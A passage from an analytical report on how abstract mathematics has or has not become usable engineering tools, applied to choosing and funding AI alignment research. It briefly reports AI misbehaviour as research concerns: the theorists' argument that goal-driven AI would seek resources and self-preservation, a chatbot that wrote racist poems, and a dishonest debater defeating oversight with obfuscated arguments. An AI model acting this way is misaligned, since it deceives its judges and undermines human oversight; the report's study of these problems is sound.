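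That agreement is also the theorem's weak point for alignment, because an AI system might predict the world much better than people do. *Natural Latents* offers a partial answer. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents for those parts carry over to a new theory that explains how the parts interact. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it inside a network with billions of weights. A concept such as fairness also may not be a natural latent.

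Natural latents are at level 1 because the worked examples in the natural latents paper illustrate the definition and don't apply it to an AI system. We found no direct test of the mediation and redundancy conditions on a trained network, and no outside or laboratory use. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that vision and language models agree more about which items are similar as the models get larger, which is encouraging but doesn't test either condition.

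Experiments can test whether a proved theorem is useful, though they can't refute it. Researchers could pick human concepts that come close to meeting both conditions and look for them in networks that predict the same data well. If they usually couldn't recover the concepts, the theorem would offer little help with real systems.

### Logical induction

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, did much of the early work. One problem in the field was that ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner could not be 10% confident that a distant digit of π is 7, because the digit follows from the definition of π. But real reasoners, including AI systems, have to guess the results of calculations they haven't finished.

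In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution called *logical induction*. They imagine a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price acts as a probability. The prices are reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is 7" at 0.30 for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each. About a tenth of the shares would eventually pay out, so the trader would gain 0.20 per share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. In a market that meets the condition, the prices of such statements must therefore approach about 0.10, even though the market has not yet computed the digits.

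Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices this way. It simulates more and more traders over time. Each day it uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, to find prices at which the traders together cannot profit. The prices eventually satisfy the laws of probability and reflect every pattern an efficient trader could exploit. But the algorithm is far too slow to run on useful problems, and their proof guarantees little about how good the prices are on any given day.

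### Infra-Bayesianism

A second problem is that standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. But an agent is smaller than the world it shares with people, other AI systems and copies of itself, so it can't store a complete description of that world.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set $C$ of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst-case result:

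$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ measures how well things go for the agent. The idea builds on decades of work by economists and statisticians on decisions with imprecise probabilities.

For example, an agent might know that every second output of a machine is 1 with probability 0.8, and know nothing about the others. If it can bet £1 at even odds, betting on 1 at the predictable steps earns an average of 60p each time, whatever happens at the others. At the unpredictable steps, the same bet always loses £1 in the worst case, so an agent that prepares for the worst won't make it. Such an agent can use what it knows without assuming anything about the other outputs, but it may pass up good opportunities.

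Kosoy's wider aim is to prove that certain learning agents are aligned, and then to find versions efficient enough to build. According to UK AISI, the missing step is to prove guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware. Existing theory often relies on idealised learners that consider every possible computer program. UK AISI asks for a language of hypotheses in which good planning takes a manageable amount of computation, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

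Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are both at level 1 on the adoption scale. Other theorists have extended them, but that doesn't count as use, and no laboratory is known to have relied on either.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI never expected its theorems to become software directly. In 2018 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared its research to learning how orbits work before aiming a rocket at the Moon, because engineers who lacked the basic concepts would not know which calculations to do. On this view, logical induction succeeded because it replaced a vague question with a precise one.

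It is hard to tell whether a new concept in agent foundations brings a safe system any closer. In physics, experiments eventually expose a wrong theory. Critics say that agent foundations has no comparable check, and that its results would look the same if language models had never been invented. Defenders reply that this generality is deliberate, because the systems that most need aligning may not resemble today's. Both points can be true, but generality makes it harder to notice when the research has gone wrong.

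In 2020 MIRI reported that a separate line of research, started in 2017 and kept mostly private, had fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It judged that alignment research had moved too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed before AI became catastrophically dangerous, so it would argue for an international halt to frontier development. Later that year Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left to continue their work independently.

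MIRI therefore gave up on finishing the work in time, but did not conclude that the mathematics was wrong. Its decision depended on two views held by its leaders: they expected dangerous AI to arrive soon, and they were much more pessimistic about the risk than most researchers are. Someone who expects more time could accept MIRI's account of its progress and still continue the work.

Resolution hopes that AI can speed up the theory, and that parts of agent foundations can improve existing training methods before the theory is complete. Current models are good at proving theorems. But Resolution's founders note that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and most of the work in agent foundations is choosing definitions.

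A modest test would be to build a small learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism and place it in environments that none of its hypotheses fully describes. The agent would have to do better than existing methods for learning under uncertainty while using a similar amount of computation. Repeated failure would be evidence against the practical usefulness of infra-Bayesianism, though not against its theorems. A similar test of logical induction would first require an algorithm fast enough to run.

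## How often imports became tools, and what separates the used from the unused

None of the mathematically ambitious alignment agendas has passed level 3 of the adoption scale, but most of them are young and have had less time to gain users than the engineering cases.

| Mathematics | Problem | First application | Incumbent method | Level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homology | Gaps in sensor coverage | 2005 | Locating the sensors, or estimating coverage statistically | 2 | No use found |
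| Sheaves | Combining sensor readings | 2010s | Kalman filters and other statistics | 3 | No use found |
| Cube complexes | Moving robots; danger in gridworlds | 2004; 2022 | Planners that sample likely moves; subtracting coordinates | 2 | No use found |
| Topos theory | Keeping aircraft apart | 2017 | Separate models that engineers combine in their heads | 2 | No use found |
| Lattice theory | Run-time errors in flight software | 1977 | Testing | 4 | 49 years from Tarski's theorem |
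| Real algebraic geometry | Stability of control systems | 2000 | Linear analysis and simulation | 4 | 35 to 47 years from the Positivstellensatz |
| Type theory | Correctness of software | By about 2000 | Testing and design reviews | 5 | About 60 years from Church, or 30 from the logic behind Rocq |

The table leaves out differential dynamic logic, which reached level 4, because Platzer designed it for the kind of system it verifies.

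Much of each lag passed before anyone tried to apply the theorem. Lattice theory reached Airbus at most 27 years after the Cousots' paper. Sums of squares reached outside users between 9 and 21 years after Parrilo's thesis, depending on whether the F/A-18 study counts as outside use. It has been 21 years since Ghrist and Muhammad applied homology to coverage, and 22 since the application of cube complexes, so the lack of users is fairly strong evidence against those two applications. For temporal type theory it has been only nine years, which is too soon to tell.

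### How little a hand-picked list proves

Three of the seven imports (43%) became usable tools, but those three are on the list because they succeeded. Adding three more famous successes would raise the figure to 60%.

The four unused cases look more informative. Let $p$ be the share of such imports that become tools, and suppose that before looking at any cases, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Four independent failures have probability $(1-p)^4$, so the updated probability density is

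$$5(1-p)^4.$$

If we start with a uniform prior on the success rate $p$, four failures in four attempts give a posterior mean of 1/6. The 95% upper bound is 45%, the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^5=0.05$. The four failures are therefore compatible with nearly half of all such imports succeeding.

Even this estimate is too precise. Ghrist worked on homology, sheaves and cube complexes, so those three cases may share the same strengths and weaknesses. Counting them as one case and topos theory as another raises the mean to 25% and the upper bound to 63%. Searches can also miss real users, especially military ones. If all four cases are independent but each search had only an even chance of finding an existing user, the mean would be 31% and the upper bound 79%.

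The starting assumption matters too. Someone who expected about 10% of imports to succeed, with a prior proportional to $(1-p)^8$, would lower that estimate only to about 7% after four failures. The four may also be atypical, since looking for doubtful cases tends to turn up unused ones.

### From papers to patents

In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced citations among 32 million papers and 4.8 million US patents, whereas arguments about the value of basic research usually consist of examples. A paper has distance 1 if a patent cites it, distance 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on.

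*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a patent through a chain of citations. Mathematics is the field farthest from patents, with a mean distance of 4.97 citation links, so a typical connected mathematics paper reaches a patent through about four other papers. Across all fields, the mean delay is 6.66 years for papers at distance 1 and 19.62 years for papers at distance 6.

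The 80% is not a success rate on the adoption scale, because researchers cite papers for many reasons, including courtesy and background, and a patent five citation steps away may not depend on the original theorem at all.

The delays are also hard to compare with the lags of 30 to 60 years in the table, because the date ranges of the papers and patents make delays look shorter. Ahmadpoor and Jones used papers from 1945 to 2013 and patents from 1976 to 2015, so a paper from 1990 could not show a delay of more than 25 years, and Church's 1940 paper is too old to be in the data.

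Patents are a particularly poor guide to software and safety practice. An engineer can use a verified compiler or an open-source proof assistant that nobody has patented. A regulator who accepts a proof issues a certification record, and an airline that changes a procedure writes a manual. Patent law also limits patents on mathematical methods as such. And because an inventor can patent something that nobody ever uses, a patent is neither necessary nor sufficient for level 4.

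Universities and non-profits produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while the patents came mostly from companies. Ideas are normally put to use by outsiders, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a successful mathematical import.

### A database of applied topology

Cipra's *Homology* reports that Ghrist predicted coming generations of engineers would embrace homology. The prediction has not held for sensor coverage, but it has held up better in data analysis. Topological data analysis uses persistent homology and related tools to describe the shape of a dataset. *DONUT* (Giunti, Lazovskis and Rieck, 2023) describes a database of its applications that grew from a list of about 10 papers to 431 entries.

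A paper qualifies for the database if it uses one of these tools to analyse data and is publicly available as a publication or preprint, even if nobody has acted on the result. Some entries may belong at level 4, for example if epilepsy researchers chose topology for their own work, while others are trials by the method's developers. The database doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

It does record whether topology added anything. The label "confirm" marks results that agree with those of existing methods, and "innovate" marks results new to the field of application. Giunti and colleagues label 58 entries (13%) "innovate", but the true share could be higher because they leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

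Failures are probably missing from DONUT, the *Database of Original & Non-Theoretical Uses of Topology*. Its stated goal is to show that topology has real-world applications, and a team that tried topology and found it useless may never have published. The entries therefore cannot show how often attempts succeed.

A random sample of 100 entries, each checked for later outside use, could still be better evidence than seven famous cases. If 10 had such use, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from roughly 6% to 17%. This would estimate how often a published trial leads to use, and a published trial is a more selective starting point than a theorem.

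### Surveys of formal methods in industry

*Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for specifying, developing and verifying software and hardware. They include much of what engineers do with lattices and type theory, and methods that computer scientists designed for the purpose. Advocates of formal methods have surveyed industry repeatedly since the early 1990s.

Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods* (2009), collected data on 62 industrial projects, mostly from people who had worked on them. The respondents reported these effects:

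| | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

About 95% of respondents agreed that using formal methods had been a success, and nobody disagreed. But the team found the projects through published papers, mailing lists and personal contacts, and it warns that people who saw no value in the methods are probably under-represented. The quality figures are mostly opinions, and more than half of the projects either reported no effect on time or cost or had no data.

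In the 1980s the chip maker Inmos developed a floating-point unit twice in parallel, once with formal methods and once conventionally. The formal version finished at least three months earlier, and Inmos put the cost of each month's delay at $1 million. One comparison can't settle whether formal methods generally save time, but it is better evidence than asking satisfied users what would have happened without them.

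Three-quarters of the respondents said they would use a similar method again, but doing so seems harder. In *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a review of the same 62 projects, Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues call the move from a first use to a second an open challenge.

Eleven years later, *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) put 30 questions to 130 prominent specialists. Even among them, only 3.1% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a success, while 63.8% called it a partial success and 31.5% a failure or partial failure.

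The specialists mostly attributed slow adoption to engineers' lack of training (71.5%), badly maintained academic tools (66.9%) and poor integration with industrial design (66.9%). Only 13.1% chose the explanation that other approaches to quality work better. The specialists may be right, but they are poorly placed to judge, because an engineer who rejects a method that offers no benefit can look to them like one who is reluctant to change.

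In *Formal Methods*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) likewise see many individual successes but "no real change in industrial software development". *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek and colleagues (2024), collects successful applications and user testimonies, so it has the same bias as the 2009 survey. The 30 practitioners interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) named the need for expertise, poor usability and the work of maintaining proofs as barriers.

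*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) is a useful corrective because engineers rather than specialists wrote it. They tried several tools on their own code and found no earlier paper that combined a survey of tools with a trial and advice for industry. The report covers one team's experience, but there should be many more like it.

Most of these surveys predate the AI systems that now write millions of lines of machine-checked proof, so their rankings of obstacles may be out of date. More seriously, none of them lists everyone who tried a method and counts how many kept using it.

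### Six proposed causes

People who study or promote imports offer several explanations for why some get used. The next table checks six of them against the seven cases. "No" means the published record doesn't document the proposed factor in that case.

| Mathematics | Users had posed the problem | Engineers already ran the computation | Users can check the assumptions | Gain over the incumbent | Maintained tool | Close work with practitioners |
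|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homology | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Sheaves (sensor fusion) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cube complexes | Partly | No | Yes, in gridworlds | No | No | Partly |
| Topos theory | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lattice theory | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real algebraic geometry | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
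| Type theory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two columns match the outcomes exactly: a gain over the incumbent and a maintained tool. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone filling in such a table already knows how the cases ended. If all six causes were irrelevant, "yes" and "no" were equally likely in every cell, and two cells in each column were vague enough to be filled in to fit the outcome, at least one column would still match perfectly 17% of the time.

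It clearly helps an import if users have already posed the problem. The C language defined illegal operations before anyone built Astrée, and control engineers wanted Lyapunov functions before Parrilo could compute them. But engineers had also posed the coverage problem before Ghrist and Muhammad took it up, and that import stalled. A method also doesn't always need existing demand. Moggi's monads came from a theory of what programs mean, and programmers found uses for them afterwards.

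Familiar computation is a poor predictor of whether a method gets used. The homology test needs only linear algebra, which any engineer's software can do, but it never got beyond simulation. Verifying seL4 took a proof assistant and 25 person-years, yet seL4 found users. Familiarity may affect how quickly a method spreads more than whether it succeeds. Sums-of-squares methods worked with the solvers control engineers already had, and they reached other researchers relatively quickly.

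Adoption doesn't depend much on whether users can check the assumptions, either. A gridworld's developer writes its rules and so knows whether the assumptions hold, yet no use of the gridworld result has turned up. Conversely, people rely on seL4 although its proof assumes correct hardware, which few of them could verify. The record gives little sign that users decide whether to trust a guarantee by checking its assumptions, though they should.

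### Tools and the second use

All three imports that came into use have maintained software, but some had users before the software was maintained commercially. Airbus began using Astrée operationally in 2004, with support from its inventors, and AbsInt started selling it five years later.

The Mondex smart card, which held electronic cash, is a clearer counterexample. NatWest's developers wanted it certified at ITSEC Level E6, one of the highest security grades then available, which required a formal proof that the design obeyed its security policy. The contractor Logica wrote the proof by hand in more than 200 pages and found a flaw in one of the card's minor protocols. An evaluator relied on this proof, which no software had checked, and in 1999 Mondex became the first product to earn the grade.

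An earlier survey of 12 industrial projects, which the US Naval Research Laboratory published in 1993, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage that Woodcock and colleagues quote, the researchers found that tool support had been "neither necessary nor sufficient" for success until then. They had picked the cases themselves but believed they were representative. They also stressed support from regulators, a cause that the table doesn't include. This explanation fits Mondex well but not Airbus's use of Astrée, since neither Airbus paper shows a regulator asking for the tool.

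Tools matter more when a method is used repeatedly. Rockwell Collins, which makes avionics, first tried a specification language called RAISE on a small operating system. The attempt failed because the language was too complex and the available tools checked only grammar and types. The company then used the proof assistant PVS to verify instructions on one of its processors, which took more than 300 hours per instruction. On the next processor, it reused the theory and its experience. It proved 54 of the 80 instructions, and the effort for each fell by almost a factor of ten. The harder instructions needed new techniques.

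In the 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues, 38.5% of the specialists wanted universities to build and maintain usable tools, while 36.2% preferred to leave professional tools to industry. Many commented that academic careers reward new results over maintenance. A method can therefore succeed in a trial without anyone being paid to maintain its software.

### Practitioners with a decision to make

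Three of the four unused imports involved close work with practitioners, which is popular advice. Wildlife scientists co-authored the bear study, and Honeywell recruited Spivak and wrote papers with him.

The coverage project had engineers and money, but the coverage papers describe no network operator that needed the results to make a decision. In *topological methods in applied mathematics*, Ghrist lists an electrical engineer from Arizona State University and a mathematician from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lucent, among the members of the DARPA-funded project. When Dr. Dobb's reported the award in 2006 and asked about business uses, Ghrist offered a hypothetical one, finding holes in a mobile-phone network, for which Lucent might have been an obvious customer.

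This suggests narrowing the advice to cases where someone outside the mathematics has a decision to make that the result could change. For example, Airbus engineers had alarms to clear on their own program, the developers of ACAS X could still change its table, and MTU needed certification credit for a compiler. Sums of squares fit less well, since their documented users are researchers studying controllers rather than people making a product decision.

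### The gain over the incumbent

The most convincing of the six causes is a gain over the existing method. Simpler methods can do the work of some imports. Subtracting coordinates finds the same gridworld defects as the link condition, a GPS collar locates a bear without a sheaf, and a short hand calculation gives the same altitude guarantee as temporal type theory. By contrast, Astrée rules out errors that testing can only sample, and linear analysis cannot bound the region from which an F/A-18 recovers.

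This explanation risks being circular, though, because once engineers have adopted a method, it is easy to say that it must have offered a gain. Homology, for example, offers a guarantee that neither older approach can match when satellite positioning is jammed, which looks like a gain in theory. The table lists it as "No" because adding sensors seems to satisfy most users, but that judgement relies partly on knowing that nobody adopted the test.

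To avoid this, someone has to measure the gain before the users decide, as Inmos did, or find a cost that the new method removes. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, is an example of such a saving. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, which generated 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved about 92% of them automatically, and the rest took people 7.1 months of work. The project then dropped unit testing, which Woodcock and colleagues say reduced costs significantly.

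Such measurements are rare, so the cause that best fits the cases is also one of the least tested. The seven cases can't separate it from the other causes, because all three used imports had a problem that users had posed, a gain and a maintained tool, and none of the unused imports had all of these. An import with a large, measured gain but no maintained software would help separate the causes, as would one with excellent software but no gain.

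## What the record implies for choosing and funding alignment research

The seven imports came from engineering fields with established users and fairly stable machines. Alignment differs from those fields in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for funding new mathematics.

### Does the record transfer?

Several attempts to bring abstract mathematics into safety engineering stalled because a simpler method was good enough. Alignment already has established methods for today's models. Geoffrey Irving, who left UK AISI to become Resolution's chief scientist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies train a model's character, have models help supervise themselves, and monitor the results. But nobody has shown that these methods will work on systems more capable than people. Irving recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 trained to answer factual questions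 without being racist. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems.

When existing methods are weak, a new theory is more valuable, but the gain is also harder to measure because nobody can yet compare old and new methods on a superintelligent system. Developers who trust their current methods also have little reason to switch. Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behaviour would carry over to much stronger models.

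The target also changes faster in alignment, which on balance lowers the odds that theory will become usable. Astrée's developers could spend years fitting their tool to one family of Airbus programs, while alignment researchers face new models every few months. This counts against theory that depends on the details of one architecture. More general theory might outlast the models, but it can be laborious to use. Temporal type theory could describe almost any system, but it left people to find nearly all the proofs.

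People also disagree about what an aligned system should do. Astrée and seL4 had specifications that engineers accepted, and making proofs easier to produce does not supply a specification for alignment. Even an agreed property can be hard to guarantee in a useful form. UK AISI discusses training methods with proofs that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions could still be dishonest a thousand times, and in some settings even one dishonest decision would be unacceptable. Some of these proofs also assume that training gets close to an equilibrium, which it may not. The lack of a specification makes a usable proof less likely and research on specifications more valuable.

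The last difference favours theory, because a theorem can be useful by clarifying a problem even if it never becomes a tool, and the adoption scale doesn't measure that. Adams and Carlsson's impossibility result, for example, gives designers a reason to look for better sensors instead of a better algorithm. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hopes to repeat what cryptographers did when they turned vague ideas about security into exact definitions and then built mechanisms to satisfy them. Cryptography is a good precedent, but it is another example that advocates chose because it succeeded.

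Experiments can clarify problems too. In *debate*, a proposed way of supervising very capable AI, two systems argue opposite sides and a person judges, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Beth Barnes tried this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. Irving says that this problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, is easy to describe in theory and still has no good solution, but researchers first found it through experiments.

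We can therefore infer little about alignment from how often mathematical theories have become usable in safety engineering, because both the odds and the meaning of success are different in alignment. The causes of past successes are a better guide. If nobody needs a theory, or nobody has compared it with a simpler method, it is no easier to use on a language model than on an aircraft.

### The debate over mathematical work

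Most defenders of mathematical alignment research also support experiments. They argue that experimenters need theory to decide what to test and to know which results will hold for new systems. The aviation cases support the second claim better than the first. Sum-of-squares analysis distinguished two F/A-18 control laws that looked alike on standard margins, but engineers had already adopted the better one without it. In the ACAS X study, ordinary simulations found a fault very similar to one that the proof-based checks had found.

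Another argument is that experimenters now study problems that theorists identified years ago. For example, theorists argued that an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to gather resources and preserve itself, well before any model was capable enough to test this. This is a real benefit, and a theory at level 1 of the adoption scale could still have provided it. But the benefit is easy to claim after the fact, so a funder can reasonably ask which experiment the theory changed.

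Defenders add that theory is cheap, and that many mathematicians would not be as good at machine learning, so paying them takes little away from experiments. Both points are less true of the newest programmes. Resolution wants large amounts of computing for AI-assisted research, and its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who can lead new teams. The DARPA grant for sensor coverage also showed that money alone is not enough.

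Sceptics reply that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, intuition and crude tricks, so progress in alignment probably will too. The closest parallel is Hoare's observation that software became reliable without proof, which supports the sceptics as long as people can see and repair failures. It is less reassuring about security, which matters because a capable AI system with bad aims could behave more like an attacker than an ordinary bug.

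The sceptics also complain that abstract work loses touch with real models, and the record mostly supports them. The ACAS X team had a real table to check and developers who could change it, while the team behind temporal type theory had neither. But many sceptics would be happy for researchers to use conceptual arguments to pick methods that might work on superhuman systems, and then test those methods on current models. Resolution plans to do much the same. The two sides disagree most about theory that nobody can test yet, which includes much of agent foundations.

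A more pessimistic view is that neither theory nor experiment will be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, said in an August 2026 debate that he expects the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions" (transcribed in gustaf, 2026). Irving strongly disagreed. The engineering cases can't settle this, since none of them involved machines more capable than their designers.

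### A small allocation model

A simple way for a funder to turn these arguments into a budget is to score each kind of research by multiplying its chance of success, its chance of arriving in time if it succeeds, and its value if it arrives in time. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Research | Chance of success | Chance of arriving in time | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.1 | 0.3 | 50 | 1.5 |
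| Experiment | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Theory, with less time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 |

Theory outscores the alternative in the first row and scores far below it in the third, although only the timing differs. Theory breaks even at a 27% chance of arriving in time. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 27% from 30%, so a funder who put everything into the higher-scoring option would be relying on a difference smaller than the error in the estimate.

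Diminishing returns make the choice less extreme. The first few projects in a field are usually the best ones, and later money goes to weaker projects. Suppose that four times the money buys only twice the benefit. If theory has score $a$, experiment has score $b$, and theory receives a share $x$ of the budget, the total benefit is

$$a\sqrt{x}+b\sqrt{1-x}.$$

This is largest when an extra pound does equal good in either place, which happens at

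$$x=\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Theory should get 55% of the money if it scores 1.5 and the alternative scores 1.35, but 12% if theory scores 0.5. A funder who thinks the two timing estimates are equally likely can use their average, 0.2, which gives theory a score of 1 and a 35% share.

Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from a mistaken allocation. A funder who gives theory 55% of the budget when the right share was 12%, or the reverse, loses about 11% of the achievable benefit. Without diminishing returns, putting everything into theory when its true score was 0.5 would lose 63%.

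The square root is only a guess about how quickly returns fall. A little evidence suggests they fell slowly in UK AISI's first funding round. Irving wrote that about 100 of the more than 800 applications were very promising, and the institute funded 60. If the next 40 were nearly as good, more money would have increased the benefit almost proportionally. The more slowly returns fall, the more lopsided the split should be, so the timing estimate would again matter more.

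The model also treats theory and experiment as separate, so it undervalues theory that improves experiments. If a theorist only helps experimenters choose better tests, and their chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the score for experiment rises from 1.35 to 1.62. The theory can provide this benefit without becoming a tool, as long as experimenters use it.

### How much time theory has

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. If theory has to be ready before such a system arrives, then by his estimate any theory that becomes usable only in 2028 or later has at most a 35% chance of arriving in time.

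The measured lags suggest a lower figure. Even on the most generous count, sum-of-squares methods took nine years from Parrilo's thesis to outside use. At that pace, an alignment programme started in 2023 would reach outside use in 2032. If half of the futures without Minimal AGI by 2028 still don't have it by 2032, theory's chance of arriving in time is about 0.18. That gives theory a score of about 0.9 and about 30% of the budget.

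This estimate could be too low, because Minimal AGI may not be the real deadline. Theory could still help between Minimal AGI and the arrival of systems that people can no longer supervise. That period may be short. Reed, who interviewed Irving, reports that Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. A slowdown, which Irving favours, would lengthen the period.

Short horizons also make experiments less likely to finish in time. A 0.9 chance of finishing in time is reasonable for an experiment that takes months, but too high for a three-year study of how models change over generations. If the chances for theory and experiment fall by the same proportion, the best split of funding between them stays the same. A funder should therefore focus less on whether time is short and more on whether theory takes much longer than experiments.

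AI-written proofs could narrow that difference. Suppose proving and programming make up a share $f$ of a lag of $L$ years, and AI makes them $s$ times faster. The new lag is

$$L\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right).$$

If proving and programming became a hundred times faster, how much the nine-year lag shrank would depend mainly on their share of it. The lag would fall to about four and a half years if they accounted for half of it, and to about one year if they accounted for 90%.

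Proof took much of the effort for seL4 but little of it for sums of squares, since the solvers already existed when Parrilo wrote his thesis. Astrée shows that the last stage can be quick even without modern AI. Airbus was using it about three years after the project began, but by then the theory was 27 years old, the specification was clear and a customer was waiting. Most alignment theories still lack at least one of these advantages.

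In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments sooner than conceptual research, because conceptual research lacks a verifiable signal of progress. He counts the design of benchmarks and measures as conceptual. If he is right, AI agents may soon run huge numbers of alignment experiments while people are still unsure what to measure. That is a good reason to fund theorists who work on measures and definitions now, even if their theorems would otherwise arrive too late.

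Resolution is more hopeful about automating theory. Its founders argue that proofs, like experiments, help filter out false progress in AI-generated research. But they say their proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, and they are not confident automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. Faster proof therefore most improves theory's chance of arriving in time when researchers already have the right definitions.

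### How funders divide their money

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a mixed portfolio. It divided £27 million among 60 projects, in grants that ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000. The institute has not announced how much of the total went to theory.

The projects UK AISI highlights suggest that theoretical and applied work overlap. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test whether this makes training more predictable, using models of meaningful size. Another, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives and information to AI systems that can remember or deliberately forget. A third award funds LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system in which one component proposes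 hypotheses and another checks them. Among the more theoretical awards, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists Ben Van Roy's general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

Other awards show how quickly the sums have grown:

| Award | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, deep-learning projects | April 2022 | $16.6 million | Mostly experiments on neural networks |
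| Open Philanthropy to Timaeus | January 2025 | $1.6 million | Singular learning theory |
| Alignment Project, first round | February 2026 | £27 million | 60 projects in many fields |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | July 2026 | Up to $160 million | Theory and experiment together |

The first amount comes from Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* and the second from its *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. The Resolution grant could be worth more than 13 times that.

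These figures don't show the whole field's split between theory and experiment, because AI companies pay for much of the research themselves. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, but a small share of a large company's staff can still outnumber a non-profit's entire staff. Resolution's founders say that most of the companies' safety research is purely empirical.

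An outside funder should therefore not copy the model's percentages into its own budget. If the right share for theory is 35% of all spending, and AI companies already supply 80% of the total, all of it for experiments, then outside funders could give everything to theory and it would still get only 20%. UK AISI reasons similarly and deliberately chose research areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. However, outside funders would have good reason to pay for experiments too if the companies' experiments neglect important questions, or if independent researchers need to check the companies' results.

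### Questions to ask at each stage

After setting a budget share, funders still have to choose which theory to support. The causes tested in the seven cases can help them choose, if they turn those causes into questions and decide in advance which answers would lead them to stop funding a theory. The list below omits familiar computation because it predicted adoption poorly.

| Stage | Question | Reason to continue | Reason to stop |
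|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Whose decision would the result change? | An experimenter or developer names a test or design they would change | Only other theorists can explain what the result is for |
| Toy example | What does the simplest rival method achieve? | The theory beats it on a measure chosen beforehand | The rival gives the same answer more cheaply |
| Trial on real models | Does the gain hold on models the team didn't choose? | Predictions made in advance come true on several kinds of model | The gain disappears, or the team keeps changing the measure |
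| Outside use | Do users come back without the inventors' help? | Repeat use, and somebody paid to maintain the software | Users try it once and return to their old method |
| Safety decision | Who has checked the specification and assumptions? | Named reviewers, and monitoring that would reveal a failed assumption | The people relying on the proof can't say what it assumes |

A theory meant to clarify a problem can stop after the theorem stage, but its funder would still want evidence that someone changed or abandoned an experiment because of it.

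These questions would have been useful for some of the earlier imports. Anyone who asked about the simplest rival to the gridworld method would have found that subtracting coordinates gives the same answer. But a funder who applied the questions strictly could have stopped type theory in 1940, when there was no software to verify. The questions suit research with a deadline better than mathematics in general.

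### The questions applied to singular learning theory

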